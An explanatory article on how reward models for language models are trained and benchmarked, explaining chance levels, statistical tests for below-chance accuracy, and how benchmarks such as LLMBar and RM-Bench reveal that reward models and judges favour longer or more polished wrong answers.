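# Reward models that score below chance: measuring systematic errors in learned preferences

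## Reward models and how their accuracy is measured

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which estimates how good the answer is. Developers of large language models need these estimates because a program can't check the answers to most requests. It can test whether a sum is right or whether code runs, but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between mathematics and code, which can supply their own training signal, and general conversation, which still depends on learned reward models.

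Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small linear layer to an existing language model. This layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes this as the most common design.

Reward models have two main uses, and in both their scores stand in for a human reader's judgment. The simpler use, best-of-N sampling, leaves the policy model (the language model that writes the answers) unchanged. The policy model writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, used 16 answers per prompt. The other use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and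 an algorithm adjusts the policy model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

### From preferences to scores

A reward model is trained on comparisons rather than correct scores. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person preferred. Often another language model now chooses the preferred answer in place of a person. One of the two data mixtures that Malik and colleagues trained on contains about 270,000 pairs with preferences from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

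What connects comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each thing under comparison has a hidden strength, and that the probability of winning depends on the gap between the two strengths. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with r for the reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

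The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Training then looks for weights that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to driving down this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that A would win 82% of the time. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator chose B, which the model gave a probability of 0.18, the loss is 1.70. Training pushes the scores towards the recorded preference in both cases, but about four and a half times as hard in the second. This is because the slope of the loss is one minus the probability of the recorded choice.

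The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same results as 2.0 and 0.5. A reward of 2.0 therefore means nothing on its own, and scores from two reward models are not comparable. The model can lower the loss by using any property of the text that helps separate preferred answers from the others, whether that property is correctness or something that tends to accompany correctness in the training data.

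### Items, accuracy and the chance level

A test for a reward model works much like a multiple-choice exam. Each item has a prompt, a reference answer that the benchmark marks as better, and one or more distractors that it marks as worse. (Most papers call these "chosen" and "rejected".) The answer key is the benchmark's record of which answer is better. The reward model scores every answer without access to the key, and it gets the item right if the reference answer has the highest score. Accuracy is the share of items it gets right, regardless of how far apart the scores are.

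*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for reward models. Each test item pairs a reference answer with a distractor. If a model's scores are unrelated to which answer is the reference, the reference scores higher half the time, so chance accuracy is 50%.

RewardBench 2 compares one reference answer with three distractors. If a reward model's scores are unrelated to which answer is correct, each of the four answers is equally likely to score highest, so chance accuracy is 25%. This is higher than the 12.5% expected from three independent coin flips because all three comparisons use the same score for the reference answer. A reference answer that has already beaten two distractors probably has a high score, so it is likely to beat the third as well.

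The four-answer format is harder for good models too. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that also uses one reference answer and three distractors, calls it the stricter measure because a model fails the item if it misranks even one distractor. A reward model that scores the correct answer above each distractor 80% of the time gets 80% of four-answer items right if its errors all fall on the same items, and as few as 40% if no two fall on the same item. Malik and colleagues wanted this difficulty because a lower chance level leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score. Their benchmark has 1,865 items in six domains.

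| Domain | Items | Reference answer | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors, often subtle ones |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets an added constraint | Miss the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right result | Reach wrong results |
| Safety | 450 | Declines, fully or in part, where the rubric requires it | Comply with the request |
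| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Several equally right answers | Several wrong answers |

The 25% chance level applies to the first five domains. The sixth, Ties, has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Since the overall RewardBench 2 score averages all six domains equally, guessing would not produce exactly 25% overall, and comparisons with chance are safest one domain at a time. Some users of the benchmark avoid this problem. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves Ties out and uses the remaining 1,763 items.

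An accuracy of 35% is better than chance when a reward model chooses among four answers but much worse than chance when it chooses between two, so an accuracy figure needs to be reported with the test's format. Having more answers per prompt does not always lower the chance level. RM-Bench has three versions of the reference answer and three of the distractor, but it compares them in nine pairs, so the chance level is still 50%.

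### Where the answer key comes from

The oldest method is to ask people which answer is better. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark from 2024, bases one of its two parts on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Because people disagree, Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling for older preference test sets at 60% to 70%. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic. A reward model that scores 65% on such data may therefore have little room to improve.

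For code, unit tests can show which answers are correct by running each solution and comparing its output with the expected one. PPE's other part includes right and wrong solutions to programming problems that come with such tests, and RewardBench pairs correct code with buggy versions in six programming languages. Programs can also check some other kinds of instructions. In the precise instruction following domain of RewardBench 2, prompts include constraints such as "Answer without the letter u", and a small verifier function checks which answers comply. However, an answer can obey the constraint and still be worse overall. To address this, Malik and colleagues took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model, dropped the constraints that most damaged the writing, and checked by hand that compliance had not spoiled the reference answer.

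Answers to mathematics problems can be checked against a known result. RewardBench pairs reference solutions with incorrect ones from a language model. But RewardBench 2 uses mathematics questions from real users, which come without solutions, so Malik and colleagues had several models produce five answers each and took the most common result as correct. A language model then checked which answers matched that result. Rounding, units and long-form answers made this check unreliable, so Malik and colleagues reviewed every mathematics item themselves.

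A benchmark's builders can also plant errors deliberately. For some of the factuality items, Malik and colleagues instructed language models to slip subtle mistakes into their answers. GPT-4o labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, a second model picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers dropped the items on which the two disagreed, around 30%. For the focus domain, a language model rewrote the prompt slightly, and answers to the rewritten prompt served as distractors. For example, one user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The distractors may be good essays, but they instead discuss the bomb's environmental effects, its consequences for international relations and the shift in American public opinion.

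Planting errors takes little effort and leaves little doubt about which answer is worse, but it may make the test too easy. When Malik and colleagues compared ways of building the factuality items, reward models had the most difficulty with wrong answers whose errors had arisen naturally. High accuracy on planted errors is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the same accuracy on errors that language models make unprompted. All of these methods will also produce some items with the wrong answer marked as correct.

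### Scalar reward models and language-model judges

The models described so far are scalar reward models. They score each answer alone, so the order of presentation cannot affect the score, and the same prompt and answer always produce the same number. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a limitation, because scoring an answer again gives no new information. It is convenient for measurement, however, because a scalar reward model that gets an item wrong will get it wrong on every run. Repeatability is not a sign of quality, since a reward model with random weights would also give the same scores every time and would score about 50% on pairs.

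The alternative is to ask a general-purpose language model which answer is better, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The judge receives the question, the candidate answers and instructions, and writes a verdict, often after a short explanation. Because the judge generates text by sampling, the same request can produce different verdicts. Lambert notes that a common remedy is to set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.

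That does not correct for order, which can matter more. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that compare edited images, one judge reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when given the identical question again and 60.9% when the two images were swapped. Order also affects text judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap in 31.4% of cases on average, and the most consistent judge did so in 24%.

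These rates vary widely with the judge and the material, and they can make a judge look worse than it is. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small judges on school texts and student essays that people had already rated. The judges kept between 22% and 84% of their verdicts when the two texts were swapped. Most reversals came from pairs of nearly equal quality. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept 66% of its verdicts on the quarter of pairs closest in quality and 96% on the quarter furthest apart. The judge that kept only 22% still produced a ranking about as close to the human one as a judge that kept 78% did.

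A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first would score 0% on a benchmark that always shows the reference answer second, and that score would reveal nothing about how it judges the answers' content. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows each pair in both orders and averages the results, so the same judge would score exactly 50%. When orders are balanced this way, a habit of favouring one position moves accuracy towards the chance level but cannot take it below.

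How ties are scored can change the chance level. *Open Rubric System* (2026) declares a winner only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. A judge that guesses at random each time picks the reference answer twice in only a quarter of pairs. If ties score zero, guessing scores 25% on a two-answer benchmark, so a result of 30% is above chance. Malik and colleagues avoid this by giving partial credit for ties when judges rate answers separately from 1 to 10. A judge that gives the reference answer and one distractor the same top rating gets half a point, and one that rates all four answers equally gets a quarter, the same as guessing.

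These complications do not arise for a scalar reward model on a benchmark of pairs. Guessing scores 50% there, so a much lower score needs some other explanation. In one case the explanation is known. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained a few poor reward models as controls, using data with the preferences reversed, and one of them scored 21.9% on RewardBench. Developers of ordinary reward models do not reverse their data on purpose, so a score of 20% from one of those models remains to be explained.

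## What a score below chance shows and how to test for it

Random errors alone can't explain a score of 20% on pairs. Suppose a reward model would rank a share p of the pairs correctly, and random disturbances then reverse each verdict with probability ε. Its accuracy becomes

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) applies the same formula to accidental reversals of preference labels. If accuracy without reversals, p, is 80% and one label in five is flipped, accuracy falls to 68%. If half are flipped, accuracy is 50% whatever p was. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels at random multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, so noise can move accuracy closer to 50% but not past it. Reversing more than half of the labels would be a systematic error, not noise. A reward model that reliably scores 20% would therefore score 20%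 or less without the noise.

Noise in the training labels has a similar effect. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the two answers in a random share of training pairs, using four public datasets and base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels swapped, the reward models still reached 79% to 95% of their full accuracy, but their predicted probability that the reference answer would win moved towards 0.5. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped up to 50% of the labels in Anthropic's preference data and trained two kinds of reward model with several random seeds each. Accuracy fell to chance only when half the labels were swapped. The share of confident correct verdicts fell from 39% to almost nothing, while confident wrong verdicts did not become more common.

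A reward model's accuracy on pairs falls below chance only if it consistently tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones. Some feature that raises the score must be more common, or stronger, in the distractors than in the reference answers.

Clinicians use a similar inference to detect faked impairments. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (2019) that when people must choose between two options, those with a genuine impairment score around chance, while those who avoid the right answers score below it. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who appeared to have an intellectual disability. When asked which of two small sets of coins was worth more, the suspect picked the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing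 would choose wrong ten times in a row about 0.1% of the time, so the suspect could evidently tell which set was worth more.

That last step does not carry over to reward models. A person has to know the right answer to avoid it, but a reward model that favours long answers will score below chance wherever the distractors are much longer, even if it can't detect factual errors. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) also lists systematic errors by the listener, the examiner or the equipment as possible causes of a hearing-test result below chance. The equivalent of faulty equipment here would be an evaluation script that reads the two answers in the wrong order, which a tester should rule out first.

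### How much a wrong verdict reveals

A score of 30% on pairs carries as much information about the answer key as a score of 70%. Suppose the two answers appear in random order, so that the position of the reference answer is initially worth one bit of uncertainty. If the reward model's accuracy is a, and it errs equally often in both positions, its verdict removes 1 − H(a) bits, where

H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

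The binary entropies H(0.7) and H(0.3) are both about 0.88 bits, so a model with 70% accuracy and one with 30% accuracy each supply about 0.12 bits per pair. A model with 50% accuracy supplies no information, while one with 0% accuracy supplies the full bit, because the reference answer is always the one it ranked lower.

To use this information, one has to know that the model scores below chance on this kind of item and reverse its verdicts only there. Reversing all its verdicts would not solve the problem, because a reward model that scores 30% on one set of pairs and 90% on another would then score 70% and 10%.

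### A simple model of the pull

It helps to split the gap between the two scores into parts. Let q be the average amount by which the score favours the reference answer because of its quality, and s the average amount by which it favours the distractor because of some other feature, such as length. The gap on any one item also varies around its average q − s, and if that variation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ,

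accuracy = Φ((q − s) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table starts from a fairly good reward model and makes it worse in different ways.

| Case | q | s | σ | (q − s) / σ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little noise, no pull | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 84% |
| Heavy noise, no pull | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0.13 | 55% |
| Little noise, strong pull | 1 | 1.84 | 1 | −0.84 | 20% |
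| Heavy noise, strong pull | 1 | 1.84 | 8 | −0.11 | 46% |

The second case never drops below 50%, however large σ becomes. The fourth has the same bias as the third, but more noise raises its accuracy to 46%, close enough to 50% that a small test might miss the problem. A very noisy reward model can therefore score higher on misleading items than a precise one with the same bias.

Accuracy determines only the ratio. A score of 20% fits a model that rewards quality (q = 1) but rewards the misleading feature more (s = 1.84), and it also fits one that ignores quality (q = 0, s = 0.84). It also fits a model that penalizes quality and has no separate pull from the misleading feature (q = −0.84, s = 0), as a model trained on reversed preferences might. Distinguishing these cases requires a different experiment, such as changing the suspect feature while leaving the rest of the answer alone.

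### What an average can hide

A test set usually mixes items on which the misleading feature favours the distractor with easier items on which it doesn't. If 70% of the items are easy, and the model gets 90% of those and 20% of the others right, its overall accuracy is 69%. A reader who sees only the overall accuracy can't tell that the model gets 80% of a recognisable kind of item wrong.

A reward model that Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trained for *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows the same pattern on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each answer in several styles. It scored 59% overall, 90% where the reference answer had the more elaborate style, and 22.5% where the distractor did.

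Opposite pulls can also cancel completely. Suppose a reward model with q = 0 responds only to length, and the distractor is longer in half of the pairs and shorter by the same amount in the other half. Accuracy is Φ(−s/σ) on the first half and Φ(s/σ) on the second. These add up to 1, so the average is exactly 50%. An average of 50% or more is therefore no evidence that a reward model is free of misdirection. An average reliably below 50% does show that at least one kind of item in the set misleads it.

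### Testing whether a low score is real

A scalar reward model would give the same scores on a second run, so the randomness in a significance test has to come from the choice of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger population. When each item is a pair of answers, the null hypothesis is that the reward model would rank the reference answer higher in half of that population.

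If the model has a 50% chance of getting each item right and the items are independent, the number of correct items follows a binomial distribution. The probability of getting 40 or fewer right out of 100 is then about 0.03. This one-sided p-value is appropriate if the tester planned to look only for scores below chance. A tester looking for departures from chance in either direction would double it, to about 0.06.

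The p-value has to include every result at least as low as the one observed. Steffens and colleagues instead compared the probability of the exact number of correct answers with 0.05, which is too lenient on long tests. Guessing gives exactly 45 correct answers out of 100 4.8% of the time, so their rule would count that score as significantly below chance, although guessing gives 45 or fewer about 18% of the time.

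The further a reward model's true accuracy falls below chance, the fewer pairs a test needs to detect the shortfall. If the true accuracy is 20%, a test on 20 independent pairs will detect the shortfall at the 5% level about four times out of five. If the true accuracy is 45%, the test needs more than 600 pairs for the same chance of detection.

Ties need a rule here too. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie between the two scores as half correct, which keeps chance at 50%. If ties counted as errors, a reward model that gave every answer the same score would get 0%.

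The binomial calculation assumes that items are independent, so it fails when several come from the same prompt. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how RM-Bench uses a language model to rewrite each detailed, formatted answer in two plainer styles, one of them short. Each prompt then has nine comparisons based on only six scores, and a single error in processing the prompt may make all nine wrong.

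Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much correlated results increase the variance of an average, and *GYROval* (2026) applies it to the evaluation of language models. If each prompt supplies n comparisons whose results have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(n − 1). Suppose a reward model scores 47% on 900 comparisons, nine from each of 100 prompts. If the comparisons were independent, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.04. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5, so the 900 comparisons give the same precision as 180 independent ones, and the p-value rises to about 0.21.

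Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors, which estimates this dependence by adding up how much results within each prompt vary together. On one reading-comprehension test that asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one, and on another it was only 10% larger. *GYROval* warns that such corrections tend to understate the error when there are fewer than about 50 clusters. Adding rewrites to a benchmark with 30 prompts does not solve this problem, because the benchmark still has only 30 clusters.

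**Many subsets.** If a tester splits a benchmark into 20 subsets of 100 independent pairs and reports the worst one, that subset will often appear to be below chance just by luck. With pure guessing, the chance that at least one subset has 40 or fewer right is about 44%. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of subsets, so a subset here must have 35 or fewer right, rather than 41 or fewer, to count as below chance. Holm's method is slightly less strict because it uses this threshold only for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others.

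The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the write-up. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for such tests, applied Holm's method to all 36 comparisons among nine language models on a knowledge test. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant, even though the test has 14,042 questions. Testing ten reward models on 20 subsets already involves 200 comparisons.

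If a tester chooses a subset by looking at the results, no statistical correction can make the test valid. Anyone could collect a reward model's errors on a benchmark into a subset with 0% accuracy. Testers have to define the subset using the prompts and answers, or using a separate set of items. Benchmarks that keep only the items earlier reward models failed have a milder form of the same problem.

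Scores below chance can also arise when training and test items come from the same small pool. If longer answers happen to win more often in the training part than in the whole pool, they must win less often in the part left for testing, and a model that learned to favour length will do badly there. Gais and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, found that with small samples and weak effects, cross-validation, which rotates the training and test parts, can produce accuracies well below chance. Benchmarks built separately from the training data avoid this problem.

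### Items with four answers

With four answers per item, an accuracy of 16% leaves 84% of the picks for the three distractors, an average of 28% each, so at least one must be picked more often than the 25% expected from guessing. This is informative only if the same kind of distractor can be identified across items, for example if one is always the longest. If the picks are spread evenly, at 28% each, a better explanation might be a feature of the reference answers that lowers their scores. On 100 independent items, guessing gives 17 or fewer correct answers about 4% of the time.

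A wrong pick gives less information on items with four answers than on pairs, because it rules out only one of the four. A reward model that never chose the reference answer, and chose the three distractors equally often, would give 0.42 bits of information per item about which answer is the reference, compared with 2 bits for a perfect model.

A score below 25% with four answers is also weaker evidence of a pull toward wrong answers than a score below 50% on pairs. Suppose all answers have the same average score, but distractors' scores vary widely while reference answers always score close to the average. The reference answer then outscores each distractor half the time, and the three comparisons are almost independent, so it outscores all three only about 12.5% of the time. Accuracy is half the chance level even though no feature of the distractors raises their average score. Comparing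 the reference answer with each distractor separately reveals this, since all three pairwise accuracies would be about 50%.

### Is a coin flip the right baseline?

The tests so far compare a reward model with random guessing, but a reward model that lacks the relevant knowledge doesn't guess at random. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can pick which of two answers better suits a particular user. Reward models that received no information about the user still scored 70% to 75%, because clear structure and constructive advice tend to suit most people. A judge that received the user's criteria scored about 98% to 99%. General preferences happened to agree with the answer key here, but on a test set where they disagreed, the same models would score below 50%.

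Training on random labels gives a model no reason to learn even those general preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues tried this while testing how well their training method works on bad data. Annotators had rated each pair on a seven-step scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and in the most extreme condition the researchers replaced every rating with a random one. The resulting reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 53.2% on RewardBench and 45.2% on RM-Bench. The researchers took these averages as confirmation that the model had learned essentially nothing.

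The model's average scores look like guessing, but its category scores do not. On RewardBench it scored 66.8% on reasoning and 44.1% on the harder chat items. On RM-Bench it scored 54.2% where the reference answer had the more elaborate style, 37.1% where the distractor did, and 39.8% on safety. RM-Bench has more than 1,000 prompts, so even if each prompt is counted only once, 37.1% is about eight standard errors below 50%. The same recipe with clean labels scored 41.8% on those items. By the binomial test, both models are clearly below chance on them, including the first, which had no preferences to learn from.

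Wu's experiment suggests that such a model might be responding to the length of an answer. After training with half of the labels swapped, which leaves no usable preference in the data, the rank correlation between an answer's score and its length was 0.39. Length therefore explains part of the order but leaves much of it unexplained. The ordinary correlation was only 0.15 because the scores had shrunk towards zero, but accuracy depends only on their order. Wu's reward models scored at chance on test pairs from Anthropic's data, but the same tendency to score longer answers higher would push them below chance on a benchmark whose distractors are mostly longer than the correct answers.

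A reward model starts from a base model that already represents length, format, language and topic. A new layer on top combines these features into a score, using weights that are initially random. Training on random labels doesn't teach the model to ignore any of these features, so the final score still depends on some mixture of them.

The direction of that mixture is a matter of chance. Suppose a developer reversed the sign of every starting weight in the new layer and also swapped every training label. Training would follow the same steps, but every score would have the opposite sign. With random labels and random starting weights, both versions are equally likely, so a run that scores 37% on a set of pairs is as likely as one that scores 63%. The average over many seeds is therefore 50%, but the spread between seeds can be much wider than a binomial distribution would predict. A single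 random-label model, such as the one that Afsharrad and colleagues trained, is only one draw from the distribution across seeds and is little evidence of how wide that distribution is.

On items with four answers, even the average may differ from chance. If the reference answer is usually of medium length, a model that ranks answers by length will rarely choose it, whether it prefers longer or shorter answers.

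### Which comparison models a test needs

The main comparison is with reward models trained on random labels, using the same base model, training data and settings as the model under test but different seeds. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes the general method, which is to shuffle the labels and retrain many times to find the range of accuracy when there is nothing to learn. If k of the n shuffled models score as low as the model under test or lower, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), so a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffled models. Training that many large reward models takes a lot of compute, but a handful would show whether a score of 37% is unusual.

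The random-label models need to share a base model with the reward model they are compared with, because the base model affects which features a reward model learns. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

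The model trained on the real labels should also be trained with several seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which studies language models that write answers, repeated one training recipe with only the seed changed and found that results varied about twice as much as sampling error on 1,000 test items would suggest. If a reward model scores 40% with one seed and 52% with the next, the low score comes from that run, not from the data or the method.

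People who download a finished reward model often can't repeat its training, but they can attach many random scoring layers to its base model and see how widely accuracy varies on the subset. This takes little compute, because the base model has to process each answer only once, but it doesn't capture how training changes the base model itself. A scorer that follows one simple rule, such as always preferring the longer answer, takes even less compute and shows how often that rule picks the wrong answer.

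A score far below 50% on enough independent pairs shows that the reward model errs consistently on that kind of item. Anyone who uses the model to select answers will get those errors, whatever their origin. Only a score below those of nearly all the random-label models indicates that the model learned the error from its preference data. If the score falls within their range, it may be that any reward model built on the same base model easily picks up the misleading feature, and that the preference data were too weak to correct it.

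## Benchmarks on which reward models score below chance

The benchmarks on which reward models score below chance pair a plain, correct answer with a wrong answer that is longer or better written. Their builders made the wrong answers in different ways, which affects what a low score means.

### LLMBar: polished answers that miss the instruction

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't. They took 100 pairs from existing preference data, dropping or repairing those where the choice was a matter of taste. For the other 319, the adversarial set, they used four methods to make answers that don't follow the instruction but are designed to look good.

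| Subset | Pairs | Source of the distractor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | An answer to a similar instruction in the same dataset | The user wants the surface area of a cube with side 4. The reference answer is "96", and the distractor explains a general formula. |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction written by GPT-4 | The user wants to know what "smaller fish to fry" means. The distractor explains "bigger fish to fry". |
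| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, under orders to write something that looks right but doesn't help | The user wants a nickname. The distractor offers "Nickname". |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers | The user wants to know what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The distractor describes the region and its politics but leaves out the referendum. |

In the Neighbor subset, the two answers also come from writers of unequal skill. A small 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reference answers, while stronger OpenAI models or people wrote the distractors. The small model was sometimes wrong (it gave the cube a surface area of 144), and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand.

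Zeng and colleagues then kept the candidates that fooled existing judges. Four ChatGPT-based judges compared each pair in both orders, which gave eight verdicts, and the researchers discarded the pair if most verdicts were right. They also checked the remaining pairs by hand. Team members who had not built the set compared 60 of the adversarial pairs and agreed with each other on 57, so a careful reader can tell which answer is better.

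The next table gives accuracy in per cent for four general-purpose judges with a plain prompt, averaged over both orders, and for two scalar reward models from the AlpacaFarm research project. One reward model learned from human preferences and the other from preferences supplied by language models.

| Judge or reward model | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
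| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 |
| Reward model (human preferences) | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 |
| Reward model (model preferences) | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 |

Both reward models do reasonably well on the natural pairs and badly on the adversarial ones. The adversarial percentages correspond to 118 correct out of 319 for the model trained on human preferences and 83 for the other. Random guessing would get 118 or fewer right about twice in a million tries. On GPTOut, however, the models get 24 and 28 right out of 47, both well within the range expected from guessing.

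ChatGPT scores low partly because the filter kept pairs that ChatGPT-based judges got wrong. LLaMA-2 played no part in the filtering but scores about as low, so the two models must share many errors. Both do worst on Neighbor, where the gap in writing skill is widest.

A fifth judge, Falcon-180B-Chat, scored 50.4% on the adversarial set when it had to explain its reasoning first. This is higher than LLaMA-2's scores, but it is near 50% because Falcon mostly chose by position. Falcon gave the same verdict in both orders for only 11.5% of the pairs.

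Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a judge of two-digit additions. It scored 63.9% when the sums were in base 10 but 21.3% when they were in base 9, perhaps because it was adding in base 10 by default. When GPT-4 first wrote down some criteria and its own solution, its accuracy in base 9 rose to 93.5%, so it could add in base 9 but hadn't been doing so.

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran LLMBar on four open judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Other teams had fine-tuned these models for judging. They scored between 53% and 70% on the natural pairs, but only 16.5% to 46.8% on the adversarial subsets. One of them, JudgeLM, had scored 82.4% on its own test set, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. A judge can therefore do well on test items that resemble its training data and still score below chance on others.

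Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to write fluent text also comes to prefer it. They trained a judge from DeBERTa, a language model that doesn't generate text, and it beat the four fine-tuned judges on every adversarial subset. But it still scored below 50% on three of the four subsets, so learning to write can't be the whole explanation. Judges may also inherit errors from the models that labelled their training data. PandaLM, which had the lowest score (16.5% on Neighbor), was trained on verdicts by GPT-3.5, the model used for the ChatGPT judges in LLMBar's filter.

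### RM-Bench: the same answer in three styles

An LLMBar distractor can differ from the reference answer in topic, author, length and tone at once, so we can't tell which difference caused a wrong verdict. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) separates correctness from style in chat, mathematics, code and safety.

For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then a version with a factual error. Human annotators checked both and kept 183 of the 519 prompts. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o produced several solutions to each problem, and the researchers used known results and unit tests to pick one right and one wrong. The safety items pair a refusal with an answer that complies. The refusal is correct if the request is harmful and wrong if it only sounds harmful, such as a question about bombing an enemy base in a video game.

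Most of these answers were long and used Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists). GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a detailed plain version, and summarized that version to make a concise one. In chat, the concise answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the detailed plain ones average 351 when right and 406 when wrong.

A factual error can have little effect on a reward model's score. For the prompt "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?", the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a one-sentence answer that correctly says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong answer's score by 0.19, putting it above the correct answer's.

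Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine accuracies. Liu, Yao and colleagues published all nine accuracies on the chat items for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

| Right answer | Against concise wrong answer | Against detailed wrong answer | Against detailed wrong answer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
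| Detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Detailed with Markdown | 100.0% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

When both answers are concise, the model usually prefers the one without the factual error. When the correct answer is concise and the wrong one is detailed, it prefers the correct one for only 7 of the 183 prompts, and for only 4 if the wrong answer also uses Markdown.

The benchmark reports three averages of the table. Easy accuracy is 93.3% and covers the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy is 72.1% and covers the diagonal, where the styles match. Hard accuracy is 18.6% and covers the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. The average of all nine cells is 61.3%, which suggests a mediocre reward model and obscures the fact that some cells are close to zero. Even the Hard average combines two cells near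 3% with one near 50%.

### How strong is the pull of style?

The formula from the previous section, accuracy = Φ((q − s)/σ), can be used to estimate the effect of style, where q is now the difference in correctness and s the difference in style. When both answers are concise, s is zero, so an accuracy of 83.6% means that q/σ is 0.98. When a concise correct answer is compared with a detailed wrong one, an accuracy of 3.8% means that (q − s)/σ is −1.77, so s/σ is 0.98 + 1.77 = 2.75. For this reward model, the extra detail counts nearly three times as much as the factual error.

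The opposite cell, where a detailed right answer is paired with a concise wrong one, provides a check. Style now helps the right answer, so the predicted accuracy is Φ(0.98 + 2.75), or 99.99%. The actual accuracy is 99.5%, or one error in 183 prompts. This check is weak because any strong preference for detail would predict an accuracy close to 100%.

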